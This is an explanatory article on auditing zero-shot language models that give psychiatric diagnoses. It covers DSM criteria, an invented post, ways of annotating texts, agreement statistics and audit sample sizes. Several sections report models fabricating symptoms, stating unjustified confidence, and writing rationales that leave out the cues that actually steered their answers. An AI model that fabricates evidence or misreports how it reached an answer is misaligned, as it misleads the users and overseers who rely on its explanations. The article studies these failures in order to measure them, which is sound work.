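# Unsupported and overconfident psychiatric labels from zero-shot language models: how to detect and measure them

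## What a psychiatric label claims and how a model's label can lack support

Large language models will name a psychiatric disorder when asked to diagnose someone from a social media post, an interview transcript or a hospital note, even without special training. Many of their answers are right, but others name a disorder the text gives no grounds for, cite symptoms nobody reported, or express far more confidence than the evidence allows. Such errors are hard to catch in psychiatry. No blood test or scan confirms depression, so anyone who doubts a label has to compare what the person said with the definition of the disorder.

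### What a diagnosis asserts

Clinicians in the United States take their definitions of mental disorders from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The fifth edition, the DSM-5, appeared in 2013, and a text revision, the DSM-5-TR, followed in 2022. The manual lists criteria for each disorder. Each criterion is a single condition, such as a symptom, a minimum duration or an exclusion, and a clinician who makes a diagnosis is claiming that the person meets the required combination.

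Labeling someone with a major depressive episode means making several claims about them. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), which reprints the definition in full, lists nine symptoms: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a change in weight or appetite; too little or too much sleep; agitation or slowing; fatigue; worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. At least five, including depressed mood or loss of interest, must occur in the same two weeks and mark a change from how the person functioned before. Most of the symptoms must be present nearly every day. Several are defined more narrowly than the everyday words suggest. Restlessness counts as agitation only if other people can see it, and guilt about being ill does not count as excessive guilt.

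To count as a major depressive episode, the symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's social life, work or some other important area, and neither a substance nor another medical condition may account for them. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder further requires that no psychotic disorder explains the episode better and that the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode (a spell of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy). Grief or financial ruin can cause sadness, insomnia and poor appetite that look much like depression. Under the manual, the clinician should weigh the person's history and how people in their culture express distress when judging such cases.

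Anyone who labels a person with "major depressive disorder" is making many claims about that person. Some of these claims are negative, such as that the person has never been manic, and the usual way to establish them is to ask. A short post rarely contains enough information to settle them.

Three other instruments appear throughout the research. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), from the World Health Organization, serves the same purpose as the DSM in much of the world and gives each disorder a code, with F30 to F39 covering mood disorders in its tenth revision. Rating scales measure severity. The PHQ-8 questionnaire asks people how often eight symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks and scores each from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more counts as probable depression. On the HAMD-17, the Hamilton scale, a clinician rates 17 items. A structured interview fixes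 the questions in advance so that different clinicians gather the same information. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about the diagnosis. The profession responded to this problem by adopting explicit criteria and structured interviews.

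### Who asks, and how a model produces a label

Much of the demand comes from people asking about themselves. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, including 28% of those under 30. Eleven percent of all adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition. Of the people who used AI for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a professional. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey, found that a quarter of US adults reported using chatbots to work out the cause of their symptoms, counting symptoms of any kind.

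Researchers also want labels, often for more posts or transcripts than clinicians have time to read. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies, 31 of them on diagnosis. The studies gave models exam questions, written case descriptions, social media posts, diaries and clinical notes. Only 13 of the 41 checked a model against clinicians on data from real patients.

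Clinics could also run incoming notes or interviews through a model to decide whom to assess first, but the evidence for this use is more limited. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found 66 studies, 29 of them on screening and diagnosis. Of the 66, 37 used written cases or simulations, and seven collected data live.

Many of these users work zero-shot, which means they give the model instructions and the text without including worked examples in the prompt or training the model on the task. The instructions may be as loose as "what's wrong with me?" or may name the DSM and ask for a code. The model then generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using all the preceding text to compute how probable each possible next token is. It generates both the name of the disorder and the rationale, its explanation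 for the label, in this way. A confidence figure such as "90%" is usually generated text too, though a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can compute a score from those instead.

The order of the label and the reasoning matters. If the prompt asks for the label first, the model generates its reasons after it has already given the label. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model generates the label after its own reasoning, which may include symptoms it has made up. Neither order includes a step that compares the label with the manual's criteria unless the prompt asks for one, and that comparison is also generated text.

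Early results with this method were encouraging. In *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2023) gave 40 case studies from a companion book to the DSM-5 to Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training. They told it to act as an expert psychiatric diagnostician and "apply the most appropriate diagnoses". The model named the right diagnosis in 31 of the 40 cases (77.5%) and the right category of disorder in 37. It did much worse beyond the main label, giving the correct additional diagnosis or qualifier in 5 of the 24 cases that had one. Its estimated PHQ-8 scores for 145 interviews averaged 8.5, compared with 7.9 for the reference scores, and the difference was not statistically significant.

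Galatzer-Levy and colleagues counted words typical of depression and of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in the model's explanations, and found that the explanations tended to use the vocabulary of whichever condition the model was scoring. They concluded that the explanations were accurate enough to act on in screening. But a model that gave the textbook description of depression for every interview would pass that test, whether or not the interviewee had said any of it. Experts wrote each case study to illustrate a disorder, so there was always a diagnosis to find, and a habit of diagnosing without grounds would not have lowered the 77.5%.

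A team at the University of California San Francisco later tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on cases from the revised edition of the same book and counted both right and wrong labels. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that direct questions, like those a casual user would ask, produced many diagnoses that the reference does not contain, or over-diagnoses.

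### One post and five kinds of error

A count of right and wrong labels does not reveal what went wrong inside an answer. For that it helps to take a single case apart. The following post is invented:

> We moved three weeks ago and I've slept badly almost every night since. Most mornings my mother can't get out of bed. It reminds me of a month in college when I didn't enjoy anything. Work is fine though.

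The writer asks a chatbot what is wrong. The model answers "major depressive disorder, 90% confident" and cites insomnia, low energy, loss of interest and worthlessness. The post does not support this answer, though the answer looks plausible at first because all four symptoms are on the official list and one of them is a core symptom. Even without opening the post, a reader could notice that four symptoms is one short of the threshold.

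| Symptom in the definition | What the post contains | What the model cited |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Nothing | |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | One month in college | Loss of interest |
| Change in weight or appetite | Nothing | |
| Insomnia or oversleeping | Three weeks of bad sleep | Insomnia |
| Visible agitation or slowing | Nothing | |
| Fatigue or loss of energy | The mother's mornings | Low energy |
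| Worthlessness or excessive guilt | Nothing | Worthlessness |
| Trouble concentrating or deciding | Nothing | |
| Thoughts of death or suicide | Nothing | |

Nothing in the post suggests worthlessness, so the model fabricated this symptom. Fabricated evidence is any symptom, fact or quotation that the model attributes to the text but that isn't there. It is the easiest error to prove, because a reader only has to check the text.

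Low energy and loss of interest are less visible errors. Each is a criterion match, a claim that the text meets a given criterion, and each has an evidence span, words in the post that the model could quote. But those words do not describe the writer's present state. The mother is the one who cannot get up, and the joyless month ended years ago. A program that searched the post for the quoted words would find them and pass both matches. Both are unsupported matches, meaning that the text does not justify them, whether or not the person has the symptom. A match that rests on fabricated evidence is also unsupported.

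Researchers who extract symptoms from text have written rules against these errors. In *EviDial*, a benchmark of depression interviews, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a statement as evidence only if it is about the participant and the period that the rating scale covers. They also check which parts of a symptom the statement covers, and they drop it if the speaker later takes it back. In one of their examples, a speaker complains of a week of bad sleep and then adds, "Well, actually I meant last month", which leaves no eligible evidence. The extraction prompt in *EDA* (2026), a system for assessing depression, also separates current states from past ones and from other people's experiences, and it includes a warning that general life stress does not automatically establish a symptom.

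Without those three claims, only insomnia remains, and it is a fair match because the writer reports bad sleep nearly every night for more than two weeks. But insomnia is only one of the nine symptom criteria, neither core symptom is present, and "work is fine" counts against impairment in at least one area of life. The post therefore doesn't meet the manual's criteria for the label. If clinicians read the post and gave no diagnosis, and an auditor used their judgments as the reference standard (the labels against which the model is scored), the model's answer would count as over-diagnosis.

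None of this shows that the writer is well. The post does not mention appetite or thoughts of death. Xu and colleagues point out that an explicit denial and a symptom that never came up can receive the same negative label, although only the denial is evidence that the symptom is absent. A careful reader would ask the writer questions, or decline to give a label because the information is insufficient, which researchers call abstention.

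The model's 90% confidence is also not justified by evidence for only one of nine criteria, even if the writer turns out to be depressed. Calibration is a separate matter. A model is calibrated if the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten, which can't be judged from a single post.

Suppose a psychiatrist interviews the writer the next day and finds a full depressive episode, with low mood, poor appetite and other symptoms. The model's label was correct but had no support in the post, because the evidence for it emerged only in the interview. Xu and colleagues call this "Textually Unsupported Correctness". In their example, a model predicts that a participant has no sleep problem, which matches the recorded score, but the interview never covered sleep. Such cases count as successes in an accuracy table, and they were common in the depression interviews that Xu and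 colleagues audited. They use the term only to describe a mismatch between the prediction and the text, and make no claim about how the model reached its answer.

Other error schemes sort answers differently. *MentalBench*, discussed below, separates answers that name too many disorders from answers that name too few or name unrelated ones. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) has categories for giving a wrong conclusion with no reasoning, identifying the symptoms but drawing the wrong conclusion, listing candidates without the right one among them, and listing several diagnoses with no clear primary one. These schemes help explain why a model scores badly, but they classify only wrong answers, so they have no category for a right answer that the text does not support.

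### Four routes to an unsupported label

Researchers have proposed or implied several ways a model could come to produce an answer like the one about the post, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

The simplest reason a model gives an unsupported label is that the prompt requires one. Asking which disorder a person has assumes that there is one, and asking for a single code leaves no room for "cannot tell". Two groups have tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the text the same. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, shown one section at a time. When the prompt simply requested a diagnosis, the great majority of diagnoses came before the section at which psychiatrists judged the evidence sufficient. When the prompt allowed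 the models to ask for more information or abstain, early diagnoses fell substantially, but missed diagnoses rose.

*MentalBench* (2026), a set of synthetic cases built on DSM-5 rules, varied how many answers the prompt called for. On cases with exactly one right diagnosis, models did well when told to choose only one and struggled when told to choose one or more. The prompt's instructions can therefore contribute to unsupported labels, at least for the models in those two experiments, but they don't fully account for them. Most of Presacan and colleagues' models still diagnosed a majority of the notes that psychiatrists had found insufficient, even with explicit permission to abstain. In *MentalBench*, proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave a single label where the evidence fitted two and the prompt allowed both.

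A model might also give a common label when the text lacks the facts to support it. Depression is common in medical writing and on the internet, and a post about bad sleep and a hard month resembles many posts by depressed people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues similarly guessed that Med-PaLM 2 did best on depression because its training text held the most examples of it. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with mental health professionals on first-person accounts of personality disorders, and some of its counts are consistent with this idea. Borderline personality disorder made up 54% of all the diagnoses that models and professionals gave. Avoidant personality disorder made up 15%, mostly from the models, although it was not the reference diagnosis for any of the accounts.

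These numbers are only suggestive. A model could name avoidant personality disorder because the label is familiar, or because it misread the symptoms of another disorder. *Patterns vs. Patients* favours the second explanation. A direct test would gradually remove the diagnostic facts from an account and record which labels the model still gives. Until someone reports such a test for psychiatric labels, the familiarity explanation is conjecture.

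The evidence is better for symptom completion, in which the model takes one or two reported symptoms and supplies the rest from the disorder's usual description. Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, had GPT-4 read essays in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed. The prompt told the model to score the symptoms that the essay mentioned, with quotations, and after that to estimate the ones it did not mention. Only about a quarter of the symptom scores rested on an explicit mention. For the remainder, Ganesan and colleagues fitted a regression for each symptom, predicting the model's estimate of an unmentioned symptom from its scores for the mentioned ones:

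$$s_i^{\text{imp}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_j \, s_j^{\text{exp}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{imp}}$ is the estimate for a symptom $i$ that the essay left out, $s_j^{\text{exp}}$ is the score for a symptom $j$ that it mentioned, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the two are associated. Reported loss of interest raised the estimate of depressed mood ($\beta = 0.60$), and depressed mood raised the estimate of lost interest (0.49). Trouble sleeping raised the estimates for appetite problems (0.24) and fatigue (0.18). Nearly every mentioned symptom raised the estimate for fatigue. In the invented post, the same pattern would lead a model to infer some low energy from three weeks of bad sleep, even if the mother didn't mention it.

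GPT-4's scores for symptoms that the essays left out are defensible as estimates. Depressive symptoms tend to occur together, two psychology experts who followed the same guidelines also estimated the missing symptoms, and the model's total scores correlated at about 0.8 with theirs. But the model's scores agreed less with people's own questionnaire answers when the essay didn't mention the symptom, with correlations 0.18 lower on average. An estimate also becomes fabricated evidence if the model presents it as something the writer reported. GPT-4 filled the gaps because the prompt told it to, so the regression describes how it completes a symptom list when asked. It doesn't measure how often models do so unasked.

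Lin's experiment partly answers that second question. He applied 11 open models to 189 interviews, using five wordings of the instructions. One wording told the model to rate only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported. It lowered the share of participants flagged as depressed by a median of 27 percentage points compared with the other four wordings, and the share fell in ten of the eleven models. Under the other wordings, the scores must therefore have depended on something besides explicit reports. Lin also found that each model's symptom scores were highly consistent with one another whether or not they were accurate, and he notes that a model can base all its symptom scores on one overall impression. Researchers have thus shown symptom completion under instruction and have good indirect evidence that it also occurs without instruction.

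Finally, a model may settle on a label and then write an explanation to fit it, citing symptoms that played no part in producing the label. Researchers have shown something similar outside psychiatry. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) traces this work to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted cues in prompts and found that the cues steered the answers but the explanations never mentioned them. Arcuschin and colleagues later found after-the-fact rationalisation on prompts without planted cues, at rates that varied widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

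*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. In one of its examples, a model was asked whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury and reasoned that it can't. Given a hint attributed to a professor, the model took different steps and concluded that it can. On this view, the hint changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the model didn't mention it. *Thought Branches* (2025) treats the question of faithfulness as open and regenerates the reasoning from different points to find where a hint takes effect.

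There is little evidence from medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites only one direct clinical test, in which Afolabi and colleagues (2026) deleted individual reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed. The test was small and used only multiple-choice questions. For psychiatric labels, this route remains a plausible extrapolation from other tasks.

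*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Coifman, 2026), a study of zero-shot psychiatric screening, reports that when models missed anxiety or PTSD, their rationales often listed explicit symptoms and then mentioned coping, social support or preserved functioning. Coifman warns against taking such patterns as direct evidence of how a model reasoned, so they do not establish that the models noticed the symptoms and discounted them. An auditor who reads "worthlessness" in a model's rationale can check the post and establish that the writer never mentioned it, but cannot tell from the rationale whether it affected the diagnosis.

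## Building a reference from clinicians' annotations

Anyone can check the invented post for "worthlessness" in a minute, without training. To estimate a model's error rate, however, an auditor needs judgments on hundreds of texts, and many are harder, such as whose symptom a text describes, whether the symptom is current, and whether the text contains enough information for any diagnosis. People who know the diagnostic criteria have to make these judgments. Their labels become the reference standard, so an annotator's mistake can make a correct answer count as an error or hide a real error.

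### What to label and who should do it

Annotators can label a sentence, a post or a person. Person-level labels record whether someone is ill, but the evidence may be spread across years of posts or absent from them. Post-level labels can record whether one text supports a diagnosis. Sentence-level labels show which sentences support each criterion, and an auditor can compare them with the words the model cited. Annotators should read the whole text before marking any sentence, because a later sentence can negate an earlier one.

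An audit of unsupported labels needs sentence-level and post-level judgments, and the post-level judgments must allow "insufficient" as an answer. Otherwise annotators have to give a diagnosis even when the evidence doesn't support one, as a model does when its prompt demands a code. Presacan and colleagues included that option in Safe-Psych, their collection of 1,048 Romanian hospital notes. Two psychiatrists each decided first whether a note held enough information for a diagnosis. If so, they gave an ICD-10 code and marked the earliest section at which the evidence was sufficient; if not, they wrote down what was missing.

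A yes-or-no label is too coarse for a single criterion. In *MATCHA*, a collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each symptom one of three codes: 1 if the post mentions it and the writer currently has it or is still affected by it, 0 if the post mentions it without clearly tying it to the writer's present state, and −1 if the post does not mention it. In the invented post, poor sleep would get a 1, fatigue and loss of interest a 0, and worthlessness a −1. These codes separate symptoms that a model fabricates (−1) from those it misattributes (0). Annotators can also mark the span of text that shows the symptom. The guidelines in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) called for the shortest span that still conveyed it.

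At least two people should label each text independently, because you can't tell from one person's labels how much they depend on that person. When annotators in Safe-Psych disagreed about sufficiency or diagnosis, a senior psychiatrist settled the dispute in a blinded review. With three or more annotators, a majority vote takes less work. Some teams instead talk until they agree, which risks letting the more senior annotator decide. Whichever method they use, teams should keep the original labels, because the final labels don't show which cases were hard.

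### What the annotators may see

To build the reference for Safe-Psych, the psychiatrists labeled the cases again from the anonymised records alone. Presacan and colleagues did not use the hospital diagnosis that came with every note, because the clinicians who made it had met the patient and may have relied on things they never wrote down. Anonymisation took out more of what those clinicians knew, since the team removed patients' quoted words and references to relatives and replaced exact test scores with ranges. A model scored against the hospital's diagnosis would lose points for missing information it was never given. It would also gain points for guesses that happened to match, which is worse for an audit of this kind.

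Questionnaire scores have the same weakness, because the person fills them in separately and the interview may not cover every item on the form. A score or an interview diagnosis is still useful if the auditor keeps it apart from the text-based label. The auditor can then use both to count the model's correct answers that the text does not support.

Reading the whole note first can also bias annotators. Safe-Psych's psychiatrists read each note to the end before they marked the earliest section that was sufficient for a diagnosis, and a reader who knows how the case turned out may overestimate how much the opening lines reveal. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that this may place the mark too early, which would make their test lenient toward models that diagnose early. Showing annotators one section at a time would avoid the problem, though it takes longer. Annotators also should not see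 the model's answer, because a fluent rationale that lists symptoms can lead them to find those symptoms in the note.

### What ReDSM5 and MATCHA can serve as

Two recent collections come close to what an audit needs, and each falls short in a different way.

For *ReDSM5*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025) started with 21,580 Reddit sentences that three clinical experts had already labeled for the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a self-report questionnaire. They put the sentences back into their full posts and removed duplicates, which left 1,484 posts. A licensed psychologist then read each post in full, marked the sentences that supported or contradicted any of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression, and wrote a short rationale for each decision. Depressed mood was the most frequent symptom, with 328 occurrences, and agitation or slowing was the least frequent, with 35. The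 psychologist found none of the nine symptoms in 392 posts.

This is a good fit for checking criterion matches. If a model cites fatigue in one of these posts, an auditor can look up whether the psychologist found it and in which sentence. The 392 negative posts can expose fabricated evidence, but at least some of them are easy cases. Bao and colleagues' analysis of their vocabulary points to gaming, fandom and hobby talk, although the researchers describe them as posts that may be relevant to the broader BDI-II but do not meet the stricter DSM-5 definitions, which would make them hard cases. A model could therefore do well on them while still over-reading posts about ordinary sadness.

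ReDSM5 cannot serve as a reference for whole diagnoses, because the psychologist labeled only symptoms and a diagnosis also depends on duration, impairment and exclusions. The posts averaged fewer than two symptoms each, so most fall well short of the five that DSM-5 requires for a major depressive episode. Bao and colleagues report no agreement figure, since one person made the final labels. The annotation screen highlighted the earlier BDI-II tags as non-binding cues. The psychologist discarded some of them, but such highlighting can still affect which sentences an annotator notices.

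MATCHA is larger and covers more disorders. Jin and colleagues recruited 21 annotators, not all of them clinicians, with backgrounds in psychology, medicine, linguistics or related fields. They trained the annotators on guidelines drawn from the DSM-5 and had them label 13,723 posts for 38 symptoms and 12 kinds of life event. The pay for each post was based on about one minute of work, which is little time to read a post and consider 50 categories.

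The team reports an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72 for the 6,612 posts with at least two annotators. For each category, the calculation includes only posts that both annotators said mentioned that category, so it measures how well they agreed on whether a mentioned symptom was the writer's own and current. It excludes cases where only one annotator saw a symptom, which is the disagreement that matters most when auditing for fabricated symptoms.

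MATCHA also contains a blinded audit of a different part of the work. Jin and colleagues used Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to pick out posts with explicit evidence of a disorder, such as a stated diagnosis, prescribed medication or a hospital stay. Three researchers read 100 posts the model had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. By majority vote, 88 of the accepted posts and 18 of the rejected ones contained such evidence. The model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its positive labels that the reference confirms, was therefore 88%. Its sensitivity, the share of the reference's positives that it found, was 83% (88 of 106).

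The sensitivity depends on the even split between accepted and rejected posts. If the model accepted only one post in ten from a large collection, and the share of errors within each group stayed the same, it would find 88 true cases for every 162 it missed, a sensitivity of about 35%. Anyone who samples accepted and rejected posts in equal numbers has to weight the results by each group's share of the full collection before reporting sensitivity.

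The audit tests the filter and does not measure the quality of the symptom labels. Outsiders also cannot easily use those labels to score a model, because the planned release contains aggregated statistics and derived features instead of the posts. The three-way coding scheme is probably the most useful part of MATCHA for an auditor, who can apply it to other texts.

### Self-reports, forum membership and crowd labels

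Clinicians' time is expensive, so most collections use cheaper labeling methods. The most common is to search for people who write "I have been diagnosed with depression" and label them depressed. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a review, notes that this builds large datasets with minimal manual input. But the label describes the person and depends on an unverified statement. If a researcher applies it to everything the person wrote, a post about a football match is labeled depressed, and a model that diagnoses depression from that post is counted as correct. People in the comparison group may also have a diagnosis that they never mentioned.

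Membership of a support forum is weaker evidence still, because relatives, students and people who merely wonder about themselves also join. In MATCHA, among people who posted in Weibo communities devoted to a disorder, the share with even one post containing explicit evidence of it ranged from 9% for autism to 29% for generalised anxiety disorder. The rest may include many people who have the condition but never said so, and an auditor cannot tell which they are. Some datasets rely only on keywords. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) cites one whose creators searched for words such as "depression" and "anxiety". The paper also found that only some studies report how well their annotators agreed.

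Labels from another language model are also becoming popular, but using them for an audit is circular because both models may make the same errors. If both infer fatigue from every post about poor sleep, the audit will count the unsupported labels as correct.

Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, examined the crowd workers' labels in PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 posts from a Reddit depression forum. Five crowd workers had marked which of nine depression symptoms each post addressed, and mental health professionals had done some quality control. The workers' agreement looked respectable, with a kappa of 0.67 at first and 0.85 after the professionals stepped in. However, models trained on the labels did poorly on loss of interest, and Milintsevich and colleagues suspected that the labels were at fault.

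Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 of the posts for that one symptom. She recorded whether each post mentioned the symptom, whether there was clear evidence of it, and whether the writer was describing themselves. She also marked the words that supported each positive label. She counted "I have no drive to do anything" only as a mention, because it does not show that the person had lost an earlier interest. A post by someone who used to spend hours on YouTube and no longer enjoyed it counted as clear evidence.

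Of the posts that PRIMATE's crowd workers had marked for loss of interest, Sirts found a mention of the symptom in 27% and clear evidence of it in 9%. Many of the wrongly marked posts described something closer to inner tension. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing another person, as in "he's not really interested now". Milintsevich and colleagues labeled mention and clear evidence in those posts the same way as in the rest, so anyone who reuses the labels first has to filter on the third label, which records whether the symptom is the writer's own.

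The same reread shows how much a model's score can depend on the reference. The team had trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on PRIMATE. They scored the same set of its answers on the 170 posts against three versions of the loss-of-interest label. Its PPV was 56% against the crowd labels, 30% against Sirts's looser label and 10% against the stricter one.

These figures come from one symptom and one rater, and loss of interest is hard to define precisely, so another professional might have judged some posts differently. Milintsevich and colleagues also chose posts on which DistilBERT had got at least one of the nine symptoms wrong, but that rule excluded only 30 of the 200 posts in their validation set, so it cannot by itself explain such low figures. More likely, the crowd workers shared too loose an idea of what "loss of interest" means. A kappa of 0.85 does not rule this out, because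 people who share a misreading will agree with one another.

### How 90% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.59

Measured agreement can depend on the statistic used, even when the annotators are psychiatrists. For 90.4% of the notes in Safe-Psych, the two psychiatrists agreed on whether the note held enough information. Cohen's kappa for their answers was 0.593, which most readers would call moderate, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, was 0.874.

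Both coefficients correct for the agreement that two people would reach by luck, and they share one formula:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, 0.904, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coefficients differ only in how they calculate $p_e$.

The psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and that 9% were not, and they split on the remaining 10%. If the split cases divided evenly, each psychiatrist rated about 86% of the notes sufficient and 14% insufficient. Cohen's version imagines two people who hand out labels at random in those proportions. They would both say "sufficient" for 0.86 × 0.86 of the notes and both say "insufficient" for 0.14 × 0.14:

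$$p_e = 0.86^2 + 0.14^2 = 0.759, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.904 - 0.759}{1 - 0.759} = 0.60$$

The small difference from the published 0.593 comes from rounding. Gwet's chance term, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans, writes out for any number of categories, reduces with two categories to twice the product of their shares:

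$$p_e = 2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 = 0.241, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.904 - 0.241}{1 - 0.241} = 0.87$$

When both raters use the labels in the same proportions, the two chance terms add up to 1. As one label comes to dominate, Cohen's term rises toward 1 and Gwet's falls toward 0. If the notes had divided evenly between sufficient and insufficient, with the same 90.4% agreement, both terms would be 0.5 and both coefficients would be 0.81. Statisticians call the drop in kappa when one label dominates the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 because of it. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* repeats Gwet's objection to kappa, that an estimate of chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

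AC1 is more stable than kappa, but the low kappa in Safe-Psych does reflect a problem. The two psychiatrists agreed on only about half (9 of every 19) of the notes that at least one of them called insufficient, and those are the notes on which a model ought to abstain. Most of the 90.4% agreement comes from notes that neither psychiatrist called insufficient, and these count fully toward AC1. An auditor who cares about abstention should report agreement on insufficient notes separately.

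The choice of coefficient can also change how agreement is described. In *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), two annotators labeled Reddit posts about using AI for mental health. Across 13 labels, their kappas ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 and their AC1 values from 0.64 to 0.94. The paper describes this as "substantial to near-perfect agreement", which fits the AC1 values but hardly fits the kappas. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the usual verbal scale for kappa to AC1. Readers can compute either coefficient if a study publishes each annotator's label for every item.

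### When clinicians disagree about the diagnosis

Psychiatrists who agree that a note contains enough information for a diagnosis may still disagree on which disorder it describes. When both of Safe-Psych's psychiatrists found the information sufficient, they chose the same full ICD-10 code in 79.9% of cases and the same broad diagnostic group, such as mood disorders, in 89.5%. Agreement varied greatly by diagnosis. When at least one psychiatrist chose a moderate depressive episode, both did in 91.4% of cases, compared with 36.7% for an unspecified acute psychotic disorder.

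A larger study found less agreement. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor read up to two of nine cases and chose from 30 ICD-10 diagnoses, which the team grouped into broader categories. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and 66% of the answers matched the diagnosis the case's creators intended. The match rate was 88% for the depression case and between 37% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases.

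Safe-Psych's two psychiatrists came from the same institutional setting and may share local habits, while Boberg and colleagues' doctors trained in many different systems. These doctors also could not answer that a case had insufficient information for a diagnosis, and they were not told to work through the criteria. The psychiatrists among them did not agree with one another statistically significantly more than the residents did. Having annotators go through the criteria one by one may therefore improve a reference more than hiring more experienced annotators, although neither study tested this directly.

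Everyone in those two studies read the same words. The DSM-5 field trials were a harder test. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes how two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The pooled kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the four sites ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. Kappa for PTSD was much higher, at 0.67. Structured interviews seem to improve agreement. HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 46 studies in which repeated structured interviews had a kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders.

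A kappa of 0.28 is hard to picture, but one of the sites makes it concrete. In Houston, clinicians diagnosed major depressive disorder in about 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. If $p$ is the share of patients with the diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is

$$p + \kappa(1 - p) = 0.36 + 0.25 \times 0.64 = 0.52$$

So a second clinician would have confirmed about half of the first one's diagnoses of depression. A model with a PPV of 52% against a single clinician's interview would have done as well as another clinician at that site.

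Part of that disagreement arises because patients may tell two interviewers different things. Annotators who all read the same post avoid this problem, which is one more reason to build the reference from the text. They will still disagree sometimes, and this limits how a score can be interpreted. On Safe-Psych's sufficient notes, one psychiatrist scored against the other would get about 80% on the full code, so a model that scores 80% performs at the level of a second psychiatrist. An auditor should be suspicious of a model that scores 97%, because it may have learned one annotator's habits or seen the labels in training.

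Disagreement between psychiatrists also affects the count of surplus diagnoses. If a model names an acute psychotic disorder that the final reference lacks, the overruled psychiatrist may still have given that label. An auditor who kept the original labels can separate the surplus diagnoses that one psychiatrist gave from those that neither gave, which are stronger evidence of over-diagnosis. Reporting scores at both the code and the group level, as Presacan and colleagues do, also helps. Judgments about fabricated evidence mostly avoid these problems, because psychiatrists who disagree about a diagnosis can still agree that the patient never mentioned feeling worthless.

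### How many cases an audit needs

If an auditor checks 100 answers and finds no fabricated symptom, the true rate could still be close to 3%. When a model fabricates a symptom in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance that 100 independent answers contain none is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ reaches 2.95%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate is $3/n$ after an audit of $n$ answers finds no fabrication.

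When the audit does find errors, the Wilson interval, which Boberg and colleagues used for their accuracy figures, gives a reasonable range for the true rate. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of cases and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Errors found | Cases checked | Range for the true rate |
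|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | up to 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | up to 1.0% |
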